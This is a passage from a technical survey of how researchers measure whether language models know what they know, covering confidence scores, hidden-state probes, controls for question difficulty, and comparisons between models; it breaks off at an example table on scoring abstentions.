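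Agreement is a reasonable measure if the researcher wants to study stability, or if the labels only help to choose training questions and the researcher then checks the results against real answers. It can also help label a test, because disagreement is stronger evidence that the model doesn't know the answer than agreement is that it does.

If a question has only one right answer and the model's answers are grouped correctly, the number of right answers can't exceed the size of the largest group. When ten answers split 4–3–2–1, at most four are right, so the question fails a threshold of seven out of ten. Agreement doesn't guarantee that a question passes, because ten matching answers may all be wrong. A test builder can therefore use disagreement to label questions unknown and focus on checking the answers that the model repeats.

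Checking every repeated answer may still take too long, so the builder can check a random sample to estimate how reliable the labels are. If 12 of 100 sampled "known" questions have wrong answers, the error rate for the whole group is about 12%, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The builder should also check a sample of the "unknown" questions for multiple valid answers and for answers that were grouped incorrectly. The builder can then use the checked questions to choose the threshold, as long as they measure the error rate on a different set.

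*Deep Learning-based Method for Expressing Knowledge Boundary of Black-Box LLM* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple way to score checked answers. If a model gives an answer with probability p, the score is p when the answer is right and 1 − p when it is wrong, so a false answer given with 95% probability scores 0.05. The method puts low-probability answers in a middle class, whether they are right or wrong. A test builder could treat agreement the same way, so that ten identical false answers score 0 instead of 1.

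Rewording a question can expose some consistent errors before anyone checks the answers. Kim and colleagues asked each question in up to 30 ways and compared the answers with a key, to separate errors that rewording could fix from those it couldn't. About ten paraphrases were enough to reproduce most of the classifications from the full set. Without a key, paraphrases can still reveal that an apparently stable answer depends on the wording, but they can't show which answer is right.

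A second model can help find errors that the first model repeats even when the question is reworded. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. When two models each repeat a different answer to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, so those are good questions to check first.

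## Predicting whether the model's answer will be right

Researchers can also collect a confidence score for each question and check how well it predicts whether the model's answer is right. Three scores are common. P(True) is the probability the model gives that a proposed answer is true. P(IK) is the probability that the model knows the answer, which it learns to predict before it answers. The third score is the output of a probe on the model's hidden states.

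As in *KA2L*, a trained predictor can label new questions without further sampling, but here it learns from answers checked against an answer key instead of from agreement among sampled answers. Researchers also study the scores, because a score that separates right answers from wrong ones may show that the model has some information about what it knows.

### Asking the model to judge an answer

Much of this work goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which studied four models from the AI company Anthropic, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Anthropic had trained them only to predict text, not to act as assistants.

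The researchers started with multiple-choice questions. When the options were labeled with letters, the largest model's probabilities matched how often each option was right. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made the models much less accurate and less well calibrated, because they were biased against choosing it. The team therefore gave the models a question with one proposed answer at a time and had them judge whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability that the model gives to (A).

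They applied this to the models' own answers on trivia, arithmetic, maths word problems, programming and LAMBADA, a test of filling in the last word of a passage. Right answers tended to get higher probabilities than wrong ones, and larger models generally separated the two better. The probabilities were inaccurate unless the prompt included solved examples from the same task. Without them, almost all arithmetic answers got probabilities above 0.5. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped, mainly on tasks with short answers.

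Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models than from larger ones. A model may be especially bad at spotting its own mistakes because it produced them as plausible answers. A test that uses wrong answers written by someone else may therefore overstate how well the model can catch its own errors.

P(True) also concerns a fact about the world. The answer to "Was the reserve player born in Toledo?" is the same whichever model is asked, and one model can judge another's reply, but whether a model will name the right town depends on that model.

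### Training a model to predict its own success

To get P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each training question and added a prediction head to the model, an extra output that returns a single probability. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". For a prediction p, the training penalty on that question is

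−(20 ln p + 10 ln(1 − p)),

which is smallest when p is 20/30. The head therefore learns to predict the share of right answers, and the researchers didn't need a threshold to create the training labels. They did use one for the AUROC, counting a question as known if more than half of its samples were right.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" also reports training the model to write its confidence as a percentage, but early experiments showed no major gains. Training the P(IK) head changed the rest of the model too, so P(IK) shows what a model can learn to predict about itself, which may be more than it could have reported before the training.

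On new TriviaQA questions, the 52-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.864 and was very well calibrated. The table shows its results on other tasks, first after training on trivia alone and then after training on every listed task except GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. The Brier score also reflects calibration. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% would give 0.25.

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on trivia | Brier, trained on four tasks |
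|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |

Training on trivia carried over best to arithmetic, but this is weak evidence of self-knowledge because the problems range from 4 + 9 to 622 × 363 − 596, and their difficulty is obvious from reading them. On LAMBADA, the trivia-trained model gave every passage a low probability of being answered correctly, and its Brier score was much worse than if it had always predicted 50%. Its predictions were also too low on GSM8K. After training on four tasks, they were too high there, although AUROC improved. A threshold chosen on trivia may therefore label far too many or too few questions as known on another task.

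P(IK) also changed when the prompt included relevant information, although the training questions came without any. On the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. On GSM8K, hints from correct solutions raised P(IK) the most, hints from incorrect solutions raised it less, and hints from other problems lowered it, so the extra text alone does not explain the increases.

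### Two models that know different things

A model could predict its own success fairly well by learning which questions are hard for models in general. To test for this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different training text. Model A was trained on a high-quality collection repeated four times, and model B on one copy of that collection mixed with a larger, lower-quality set of web pages. They then trained each model to predict its own success on TriviaQA and looked at the questions that only one of the models got right.

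| | Model A's average P(IK) | Model B's average P(IK) |
|---|---|---|
| 650 questions only A got right | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| 826 questions only B got right | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model's average P(IK) was about six percentage points higher on questions that only it got right than on questions that only the other model got right. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, both models would have scored the same set higher, so the scores must contain some information about the particular model. But the difference is small, and each model's average was still below 50% on questions it had answered correctly.

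In another experiment, the researchers trained both models to predict which questions each model would answer correctly. Model B predicted its own results better than model A did, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846. The two models predicted A's results equally well, at 0.863. If models had privileged access to what they know, A should also have predicted its own results better than B did. Later studies have repeated this kind of comparison with more models.

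### Reading the hidden states

A probe can make its prediction from the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model writes anything. In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained small networks as probes on Llama 2 7B for 15 types of task, including question answering, translation and summarisation. The probes predicted whether the model would hallucinate with an average accuracy of 84%. Each prediction took about 0.05 seconds, while the model took more than three seconds to write a reply.

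The 84% probably overstates how well this would work in practice. Ji and colleagues labelled a reply only when three automatic measures of its quality agreed, which leaves out many borderline replies. The probes also did poorly on tasks they weren't trained on. A probe trained on question answering was right 65% of the time on translation, and one trained on translation was right only 37.5% of the time on question answering, which is worse than chance.

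Even so, the probe did much better than asking the model. When the researchers asked Llama 2 if it could respond accurately, it tended to answer yes whether or not it could.

### What probes respond to

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a probe that predicts correctness may be detecting whether the model is recalling associations it has learned with the person in the question. These associations often lead to the right answer, but not always. A model that has often read about Barack Obama and Chicago might wrongly say that he was born there. For someone it knows nothing about, it might name Portland because that is a plausible city.

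To separate these two kinds of error, the researchers asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to complete 12,293 statements about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. They then ran each statement again while blocking attention to the person's name, so later parts of the computation couldn't read information directly from it. If the answer depended on the name, the model's probabilities for the next token should change a lot.

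They measured the change by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the probabilities before and after blocking, and M is their average, the divergence is

½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M),

where each sum runs over all possible tokens. It is 0 if blocking changes nothing. Suppose that blocking the name changes the probabilities of Chicago and Portland from 90% and 10% to 10% and 90%. M is then 50% for each city, and the divergence is 0.37, out of a maximum of 0.69.

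Cheang and colleagues set the threshold at the average divergence for right answers. They called wrong answers above it "associated hallucinations" and those below it "unassociated hallucinations". Llama produced 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

They then tested how well several signals separated each kind of error from right answers. For each kind, they trained the probes on 1,000 right answers and 1,000 errors. The table gives AUROCs for the probes, the model's probability for its answer, the number of views of the person's Wikipedia page, and agreement among five samples.

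| Signal | Llama, unassociated | Llama, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the name | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Answer probability | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

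All six signals detected unassociated errors well and associated ones poorly. The page views did almost as well as the probes on unassociated errors, although they contain no information about the model. Most of these errors concern obscure people, so a probe could do well largely by detecting whether the person is famous.

Associated errors are more common for well-known people. In the least-viewed group, 5% of Llama's answers were right, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. In the most-viewed group, the shares were 52%, 14% and 34%. Associated errors made up 16% of all Llama's errors but nearly 30% of its errors about the best-known people, who are probably also the ones users ask about most.

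The difference also affected training to abstain. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors while keeping its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. On new questions, it declined 82% of those with unassociated errors but only 28% of those with associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it declined of those it had answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead raised the 28% to only 33%.

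Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something, not whether its answer is true. The evidence is good for these models and questions, but the definition of an associated error exaggerates the contrast. An error counts as associated only if it depends on the name more strongly than the average right answer does. This selects the errors most like right answers in that respect, so any signal related to that dependence will separate them poorly from right answers. Other measurements still support the conclusion. For example, the hidden states of associated errors overlapped with those of right answers at the last token, while those of unassociated errors formed a separate cluster.

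The study also covers only two small open models and simple facts about people. The best probe's AUROC of 0.69 on associated errors is well above chance, so the hidden states contain some information about correctness beyond recall. The evidence for hidden knowledge in *Inside-Out* is compatible with this, because that probe compared right and wrong answers to the same question. It couldn't have told them apart by how familiar the person or thing in the question was, since that was the same for both.

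### Features for familiar names

Ferrando and colleagues found internal signals that mark whether a model recognises a name. They used sparse autoencoders, a tool that breaks a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each feature, they calculated the difference between the share of known names and the share of unknown names on which it was active. They looked for features with a large difference for players, films, cities and songs alike. The best were in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the altered names "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

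The features affect whether the model declines to answer. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature in the small model Gemma 2 2B, it declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening it could also make the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Editing the weights so they could no longer produce this feature made the model decline far less often. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter version and in Llama 3.1 8B.

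Strengthening the unknown-name feature also reduced attention to the name in the parts of the network that retrieve facts about it. Cheang and colleagues made a similar change by hand. The result suggests that unfamiliar names leave such a clear trace because the model retrieves little about them.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, the model declines to answer by default, and features for things it knows suppress that default. If the model recognises a name but lacks the fact in question, the same features can still suppress the default, and the model makes up an answer.

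A test that compares famous names with obscure ones can mistake name recognition for a model's knowledge of what it knows. A model that recognises LeBron James may not know who taught him in first grade, but a feature that tracks only name recognition has the same value for that question as for one about his birthplace. A better test would ask about both easy and obscure facts for the same people.

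Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a feature that predicts whether an answer will be right. The best one in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model had an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on ordinary text about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

### Asking the model directly

A tester without access to hidden states has to rely on what a model says about itself. In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 18 models answer difficult questions, then asked each one, "Do you think you know how to solve this problem?" The score is the share of questions on which the model said yes and had answered correctly, or said no and had answered incorrectly. As with the trivia results of Park and colleagues, a model can score well by always giving the same reply. A model that gets 20% of the questions right would score 80% by always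 saying no.

Many models do the opposite and always answer "yes". When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a player or film, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) shows that a model's internal scores can be informative even when its answer is always "yes". A small model judged 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises, and it answered "yes" every time. But its internal score for "yes" tended to exceed its score for "no" by a wider margin when the conclusion was valid, with an AUROC of 0.887. Moving the threshold between "yes" and "no" made the model right 81% of the time. This was a logic task, so the result may not apply to recalling facts, but recording the two scores along with the reply takes little effort.

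Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage doesn't necessarily help predict whether its answer will be right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that assistant models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, and that the probabilities of their output tokens separate right from wrong answers much better than their stated confidence does.

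Stated confidence may also reflect a model's willingness to answer more than its estimate of whether the answer is right. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* compared stated confidence with token probabilities on 1,000 multiple-choice questions and found that it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in all four models tested. The two measures were only weakly correlated (0.3 to 0.4), but each helped predict whether the model would abstain when allowed to. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence was a much better predictor of whether a model would later commit to its answer than of whether the answer was right.

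The first of these studies also shows that a model's decision to abstain can be a poor guide to whether its answer would be right. GPT-4o got 637 of the 1,000 questions right when it had to answer. When a new prompt allowed it to abstain and warned that some questions might have no correct option, it answered only 434. The 566 questions it declined therefore included at least 203 that it had previously answered correctly. Its accuracy was 69.1% on the questions it chose to answer, only slightly higher than the 63.7% it scored when it had to answer them all.

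In Gemma 3 27B, the hidden state just before the answer predicted both kinds of confidence fairly well. It explained 58% of the variation in confidence based on token probabilities and 39% of the variation in stated confidence. But it predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.59. This fits Cheang and colleagues' conclusion that a strong internal signal doesn't necessarily indicate truth.

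Some results are much more favourable to stated confidence. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for two models' stated confidence on 100 TriviaQA questions, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement among samples. But the models made only nine and eight errors. With nine errors, giving the highest confidence to just one of them would lower the AUROC by up to 0.11. Stated confidence can therefore be informative on easy trivia, but there are too few errors here to measure precisely how informative it is.

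The wording of the prompt also affects the confidence a model states. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers with equivalent prompts, the stated confidence changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. With a threshold of 80%, this reversed 4% to 9% of the decisions about whether to accept an answer. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found a larger problem in five Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters, where scores from slightly different prompts barely correlated. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that prompts encouraging a confident attitude raise stated confidence without bringing it closer to the model's internal probabilities. Testers should therefore use several wordings and report how much the results vary.

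A confidence measure can be well calibrated and still be poor at predicting which answers are right. In Ghosh and colleagues' tests, the model's stated confidence looked well calibrated because it stayed close to the model's overall accuracy, but it did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Agreement among sampled answers was less well calibrated but carried about twice as much information about which answers were right.

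Probes did not clearly solve the problem either. In most of the factual recall tests, a classifier given only the words of the question predicted whether the model would answer correctly just as well as a probe on the model's hidden states did.

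## Telling self-knowledge apart from judging how hard a question is

A predictor that uses a model's hidden states to predict its mistakes may have learned which questions are hard for any model, rather than what this one knows. This is a concern when a predictor that uses only the words of the question does just as well. Most models know where LeBron James was born, but few know where an obscure reserve player was born. A predictor that has learned only that questions about famous people are easier will therefore do well on almost any model. But it will make the same prediction about the reserve player whether or not the model knows his birthplace.

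A test of self-knowledge has to check whether a model's predictions track what that particular model gets right, not just how hard the questions are. Researchers do this by giving the same prediction task to an outsider, such as a classifier that sees only the question or a different language model. If the outsider does equally well, self-knowledge isn't needed to explain the model's score. If the model beats every outsider that learned from the same results, it may have privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer lacks.

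### Predicting from the question alone

Seo and colleagues' Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE) estimates how much of a predictor's score comes from question-side information, such as the question's topic or type. A model may get most questions right in one subject and most wrong in another. Its accuracy can also vary with the type of question. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions in the trivia collection Mintaka, but 40% of those with a numerical answer.

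Incomplete answer keys have a similar effect. ParaRel, a collection of simple facts, includes a question about Daniel Bernoulli's field of work. The only answer marked correct is physics, although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A predictor can learn that answers to "field of work" questions are often marked wrong because of gaps like this in the answer key, without learning anything about the model.

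To calculate AQE, Seo and colleagues first trained a probe on Llama's hidden states to predict whether Llama's answer would be right. They then trained the same kind of classifier on the output of sBERT, a model with only 22.7 million parameters that turns a sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They assume that sBERT can represent the topic and form of a question as well as Llama can, but is too small to hold many facts. The second classifier's AUROC is the AQE, and

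model-side contribution ≈ AUROC of the probe − AQE.

On ParaRel, this gives 0.8876 − 0.8261 = 0.0615. Guessing would score 0.5, so the question alone accounts for about 84% of the probe's advantage over guessing. On five other question sets, the AQE was between 0.67 and 0.70.

Both classifiers did much worse on ParaRel topics absent from their training data, but the difference between their AUROCs grew to 0.1279 (0.7034 − 0.5755). Seo and colleagues conclude that the probe relies more on model-side information when the shortcuts are weaker. Comparing differences in AUROC may exaggerate this shift, because an AUROC can't exceed 1 and a probe has less room to improve on 0.83 than on 0.58. The probe closed 35% of the gap between the other classifier's AUROC and 1 on familiar topics and 30% on new ones, so its relative advantage hardly changed.

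A simpler confidence score did better than the probe on new topics. Seo and colleagues told Llama to answer in one word and calculated the score from the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. Its AUROC was 0.69 on familiar topics and 0.73 on new ones. They suggest that a single number can't carry much information about the topic, so it has to depend more on the model.

sBERT is also a weak outsider. It may not know which people are famous, so a probe that detected only fame could beat it and get credit for self-knowledge. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) sets a somewhat stricter standard. It counts a probe as evidence of internal information only to the extent that it beats the strongest classifier built from features such as the year, topic, length and keywords of the prompt. It adds that research on probes usually omits this control.

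Another approach is to compare right and wrong answers to the same question, which keeps the difficulty constant. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried this after finding that hidden states improved predictions by only about 0.05 over features of the question. On 73 pairs of answers, a probe had an AUROC of 0.74, but DeBERTa, a separate text classifier, had 0.72. In a larger group of pairs, the right answer usually took longer to reach its conclusion. The text of the reply can therefore reveal which answer is right even when the question is the same.

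### Letting another model make the prediction

A large language model is a stronger outsider than sBERT because it also has information about which people are famous and which subjects are hard. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) used two models of similar size, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B. Each model answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and was then trained to predict both its own results and the other's. In the version closest to P(IK), the predictor was given the question but not the answer. The table gives the AUROCs.

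| Whose results | Predicted by Qwen | Predicted by Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.732 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.753 | 0.747 |

Qwen predicted Llama's results slightly better than Llama did. Qwen's accuracy was also higher (78.2% versus 77.6%), but this is weak evidence because Llama gets about 78% of MMLU right, so always predicting "right" would do as well. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about whether they will be correct.

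The table contains a hint of such information. Qwen's lead over Llama was 0.031 on its own results and only 0.006 on Llama's. If Qwen were just the better predictor, its lead should be similar on both. Half the difference between the leads, about 0.013, is an estimate of how much a model gains from predicting itself. The same calculation gives 0.009 and 0.005 for two pairs of smaller models in the study, and 0.013 for Kadavath and colleagues' two-model experiment from 2022. All four estimates are positive but small enough to be noise.

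When the predictors could also see the answer, Qwen judged Llama's answers correctly 84.4% of the time, while Llama judged its own correctly 80.7% of the time. Qwen knows more of the right answers, so it is better at spotting wrong ones. Similarly, in a comparison of five smaller models without training them, Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five and was least accurate on its own answers. A test of self-knowledge should therefore collect the prediction before the model answers, because afterwards the result depends heavily on which model knows the right answer.

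Xiao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on the combined records of eight models. This "generalized correctness model" predicted each model's results better than a predictor trained on that model alone, with an average gain of 0.041 in AUROC. It also predicted Qwen3-8B's results better than a version of Qwen3-8B trained only on its own record (0.867 against 0.835). This shows that much of what predicts one model's mistakes also applies to others. It doesn't rule out private information, because the generalized model had eight times as many records to learn from.

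In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) reached a similar conclusion by directly asking 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer each question in six benchmarks. The models replied yes or no. On factual questions from SQuAD, shown without the passages that normally come with them, the models largely agreed on which questions were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes.

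Moran and Whiting then looked at questions that one model said it could answer and another said it couldn't. If models knew their own strengths, the one that said yes should do better. The correlation was only 0.037 on SQuAD, and it vanished for pairs of models with similar overall accuracy. Mathematics looked like an exception because the reasoning models were often solving the problem before saying whether they could.

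The average of all the models' yes-or-no replies also predicted a model's results better than its own replies did in six of seven comparisons, even though the researchers had asked that model 20 times. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the AUROC was 0.750 using the average and 0.622 using the model's own replies. For GPT-4o, the figures were 0.751 and 0.731. This is strong evidence that stated confidence is a poor guide to a model's particular strengths, but an average over many models can predict better just because it cancels out their individual errors. A fairer test of private information would be whether adding a model's own reply to the average improves the prediction.

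### Questions on which models disagree

Other models can predict a model's correctness so well that its private signal is hard to detect. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (*Masked by Consensus*, 2026) trained probes to predict whether Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B would answer correctly. Each probe read the hidden states of either the model it was predicting (a self-probe) or another model given the same question. Over whole question sets, self-probes had no consistent advantage. Only Gemma's self-probe outperformed the probes that read other models, and Gemma's hidden states were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other two models.

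On average, any two of the three models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Suppose that Llama and Gemma are both right on 40 of 100 questions, both wrong on 40, and each right alone on 10. Predicting Llama's results using only Gemma's would then give an AUROC of 0.80. If Gemma's hidden states contain a private signal about Gemma, that signal will therefore also help to predict Llama's results, and Llama's self-probe may show no advantage even if Llama has a private signal of its own.

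Ashuach and colleagues therefore compared the probes only on questions that exactly one of the two models answered correctly, but trained them on all kinds of questions. In the test subset, Llama is right whenever Gemma is wrong, so a probe trained only on such questions could learn to detect Gemma's success from Gemma's hidden states and reverse the prediction. It would then predict Llama's success without using any information from Llama.

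On these questions, self-probes beat the outside probes for all three models on all three factual question sets. The paper reports a gap of about 5%, meaning that the self-probe closed about 5% of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC. The gap in AUROC itself is smaller. In an analysis that adds the larger Qwen3-32B, self-probes led by 0.015 to 0.034 on TriviaQA.

The same figures imply that the self-probes' AUROCs on these TriviaQA questions were only about 0.48 to 0.57 averaged over the network's layers, and about 0.53 to 0.61 at the best layer. So when two models disagree, even a model's own hidden states barely predict which one will be right.

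When trained on all the questions, an outside probe that reads Gemma's hidden states to predict Llama's success learns that signs of Gemma's success make Llama's more likely. In the disagreement subset, those signs make Llama's success less likely, which lowers the outside probe's score and widens the gap between it and the self-probe. The gap is still evidence of model-specific information, because features available to every model would help both probes equally. But its size doesn't measure how much a self-probe would help in ordinary use, where the advantage was close to zero.

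In mathematics, self-probes had no advantage even where the models disagreed. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they did slightly worse than the outside probes. This is probably because a problem's difficulty depends on its structure, which any model can detect, while success on a factual question depends on which facts the model has retained. On factual questions, the self-probe's advantage was absent in the early layers and appeared between a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the network, which fits this explanation if the model retrieves stored facts at that depth.

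Much of the factual signal seems to come from names. When the researchers replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns, the self-probes kept 54% to 75% of their advantage over guessing. Familiarity with a name is partly shared across models, because famous people appear often in every model's training data, and partly specific to each model.

### Knowing how settled an answer is

A model may also have private information about how firmly it holds an answer, as distinct from whether the answer is right. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give to the correct option. They then compared these predictions with the models' accuracy and with their consistency, which is 1 if a model puts all its probability on one option, right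 or wrong, and 0 if it spreads it evenly.

On arithmetic questions close to the training questions, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). On medical questions from specialties absent from training, they correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94, against 0.81 for accuracy). The predictions of models trained on arithmetic also switched to following consistency when the models were tested on science and medicine.

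Yax and colleagues interpret the first pattern as "third-person" knowledge, like that of an observer who has seen which topics a model does well on. They call the second "first-person" because it draws on information about the model's own state. This would explain why Llama's one-word confidence still worked on new ParaRel topics while the probe did not. But like other measures based on agreement, this first-person knowledge misses errors the model makes consistently. It also may not be specific to the model, since a question that one model answers inconsistently may get inconsistent answers from others too. Testing that would require having another model predict the first model's consistency.

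### Predicting other kinds of behaviour

Researchers have also looked for privileged access in predictions about behaviour in general. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical scenarios did better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour. Song and colleagues replied that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that a model is most similar to itself. They found no advantage beyond what this similarity explains. More recently, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models on records of their own and each other's behaviour. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

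Two larger studies from 2026 appear to contradict each other. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked 12 models how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure or break a company's rules, and compared the predicted rates with measured ones across many situations. When the models saw the exact test items, the average correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.24. It was 0.28 when the models were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves, and 0.35 when a model's behavior was predicted by averaging other models' predictions about themselves. Seeing its own past results helped a model no more than seeing the same results helped a separate model, which made better predictions from them.

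*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that self-knowledge gives models an advantage in explaining their own judgements. The researchers gave 18 models short descriptions, such as that of a patient who might have heart disease, and asked for a yes-or-no judgement and an explanation. A second model then predicted the first model's judgement about a slightly different patient, with and without reading the explanation. The explanations corrected 11% to 37% of the second model's errors, depending on the model. The researchers also tried substituting explanations from models in other families that had made the same judgement. The original explanations corrected 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more errors than the substitutes.

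Both results can be true because the studies measure different things. Blandfort and Pawar asked for a summary of how a model behaves across many situations, and the model may never have formed one. Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps predict its next, similar decision. A model that weighs age heavily may mention age when it explains a diagnosis and still be unable to say how often it gives in to pressure.

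The controls also differ. Mayne and colleagues took substitute explanations only from other model families, so their result is open to Song and colleagues' objection that similarity explains the advantage. Taking substitutes from a close relative of each model would help to settle this. Most of the benefit also came from having any plausible explanation. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations corrected 35.9% of errors and the substitutes 31.7%.

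Neither study provides much evidence about whether a model knows which questions it can answer. In Mayne and colleagues' tasks, models judge cases rather than recall facts. Blandfort and Pawar included one measure of ability, but they estimate that only about 4% of its reliable variation was specific to a model. The models found the same subjects hard, so there was almost no difference between them for self-knowledge to predict. The best evidence on factual questions is still the comparison of probes, which suggests that privileged access exists but is weak.

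### Which controls a test needs

Every test of self-knowledge should include a classifier that sees only the question. It takes little compute, and it would have shown that most of the apparent self-knowledge on ParaRel could be predicted from the question alone. The test builder should train it on the same results as the main predictor and test it on both new and familiar topics. If it does as well as the main predictor, the test hasn't shown self-knowledge.

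A language model could beat this classifier without self-knowledge, because it can judge difficulty in ways that a small classifier can't. The test therefore also needs at least one other language model of similar or greater strength, trained on the same results and making its predictions before any answer appears. Each model should predict both its own results and the other's, so that a model that is better at predicting in general isn't mistaken for one with self-knowledge. Including a model closely related to the tested one would show whether an advantage comes from similarity.

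The test builder should then report results separately for questions on which the models disagree, because self-knowledge and difficulty lead to different predictions there. These questions may be only a fifth of the set, so the set has to be large. Ashuach and colleagues had between 142 and 216 such questions for each pair of models on GSM1K, a set of about 1,000 school maths problems, and at least 1,588 on TriviaQA. A score that passes all these controls can reasonably be called self-knowledge. Without them, the score shows only how well someone can predict the model's errors.

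Judging how hard a question is may be enough for deciding when to abstain. Park and colleagues point out that lowering confidence on questions that seem difficult can make a model more reliable without reflecting self-knowledge. In the example with Llama and Gemma, Llama would raise its accuracy from 50% to 80% by answering only the questions that Gemma gets right.

To test an outside predictor in practice, Xiao and colleagues used their general model to decide which of Llama3-70B's answers to accept. With errors limited to 5% of accepted answers, they could accept 30 percentage points more of Llama's answers than when they used its own confidence score. This shows that abstention can work without self-knowledge. It doesn't show that judging a question's difficulty is enough, because the general model was given the answers as well as the questions.

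Judging difficulty works less well when the questions change. The sBERT-based classifier's score fell from 0.83 to 0.58 on new ParaRel topics. Xiao and colleagues' general predictor still ranked answers well when they moved it from MMLU to TriviaQA, but its probabilities were off by about 10 percentage points until they recalibrated it with a small sample of TriviaQA questions.

Judging difficulty also can't help with the questions on which models differ. In the example, Llama would still give 10 wrong answers and withhold 10 right ones. Someone choosing which of several models should answer a question needs to know what each one has retained. A model that judges only difficulty will also say "I don't know" when asked about the reserve player, even if it is one of the few that learned where he was born.

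## Scoring answers, errors and abstentions

The tester counts right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, whether the model decides to abstain by consulting its own memory or by judging how hard a question looks. To combine these counts into a score, the tester must decide how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. Common scoring methods weigh the two differently and can rank the same models in opposite orders.

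Suppose we give three models the same 100 questions. X rarely abstains, Y abstains on nearly half, and Z abstains on all of them.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 45 | 0 |
| Wrong | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Abstains | 10 | 45 | 100 |
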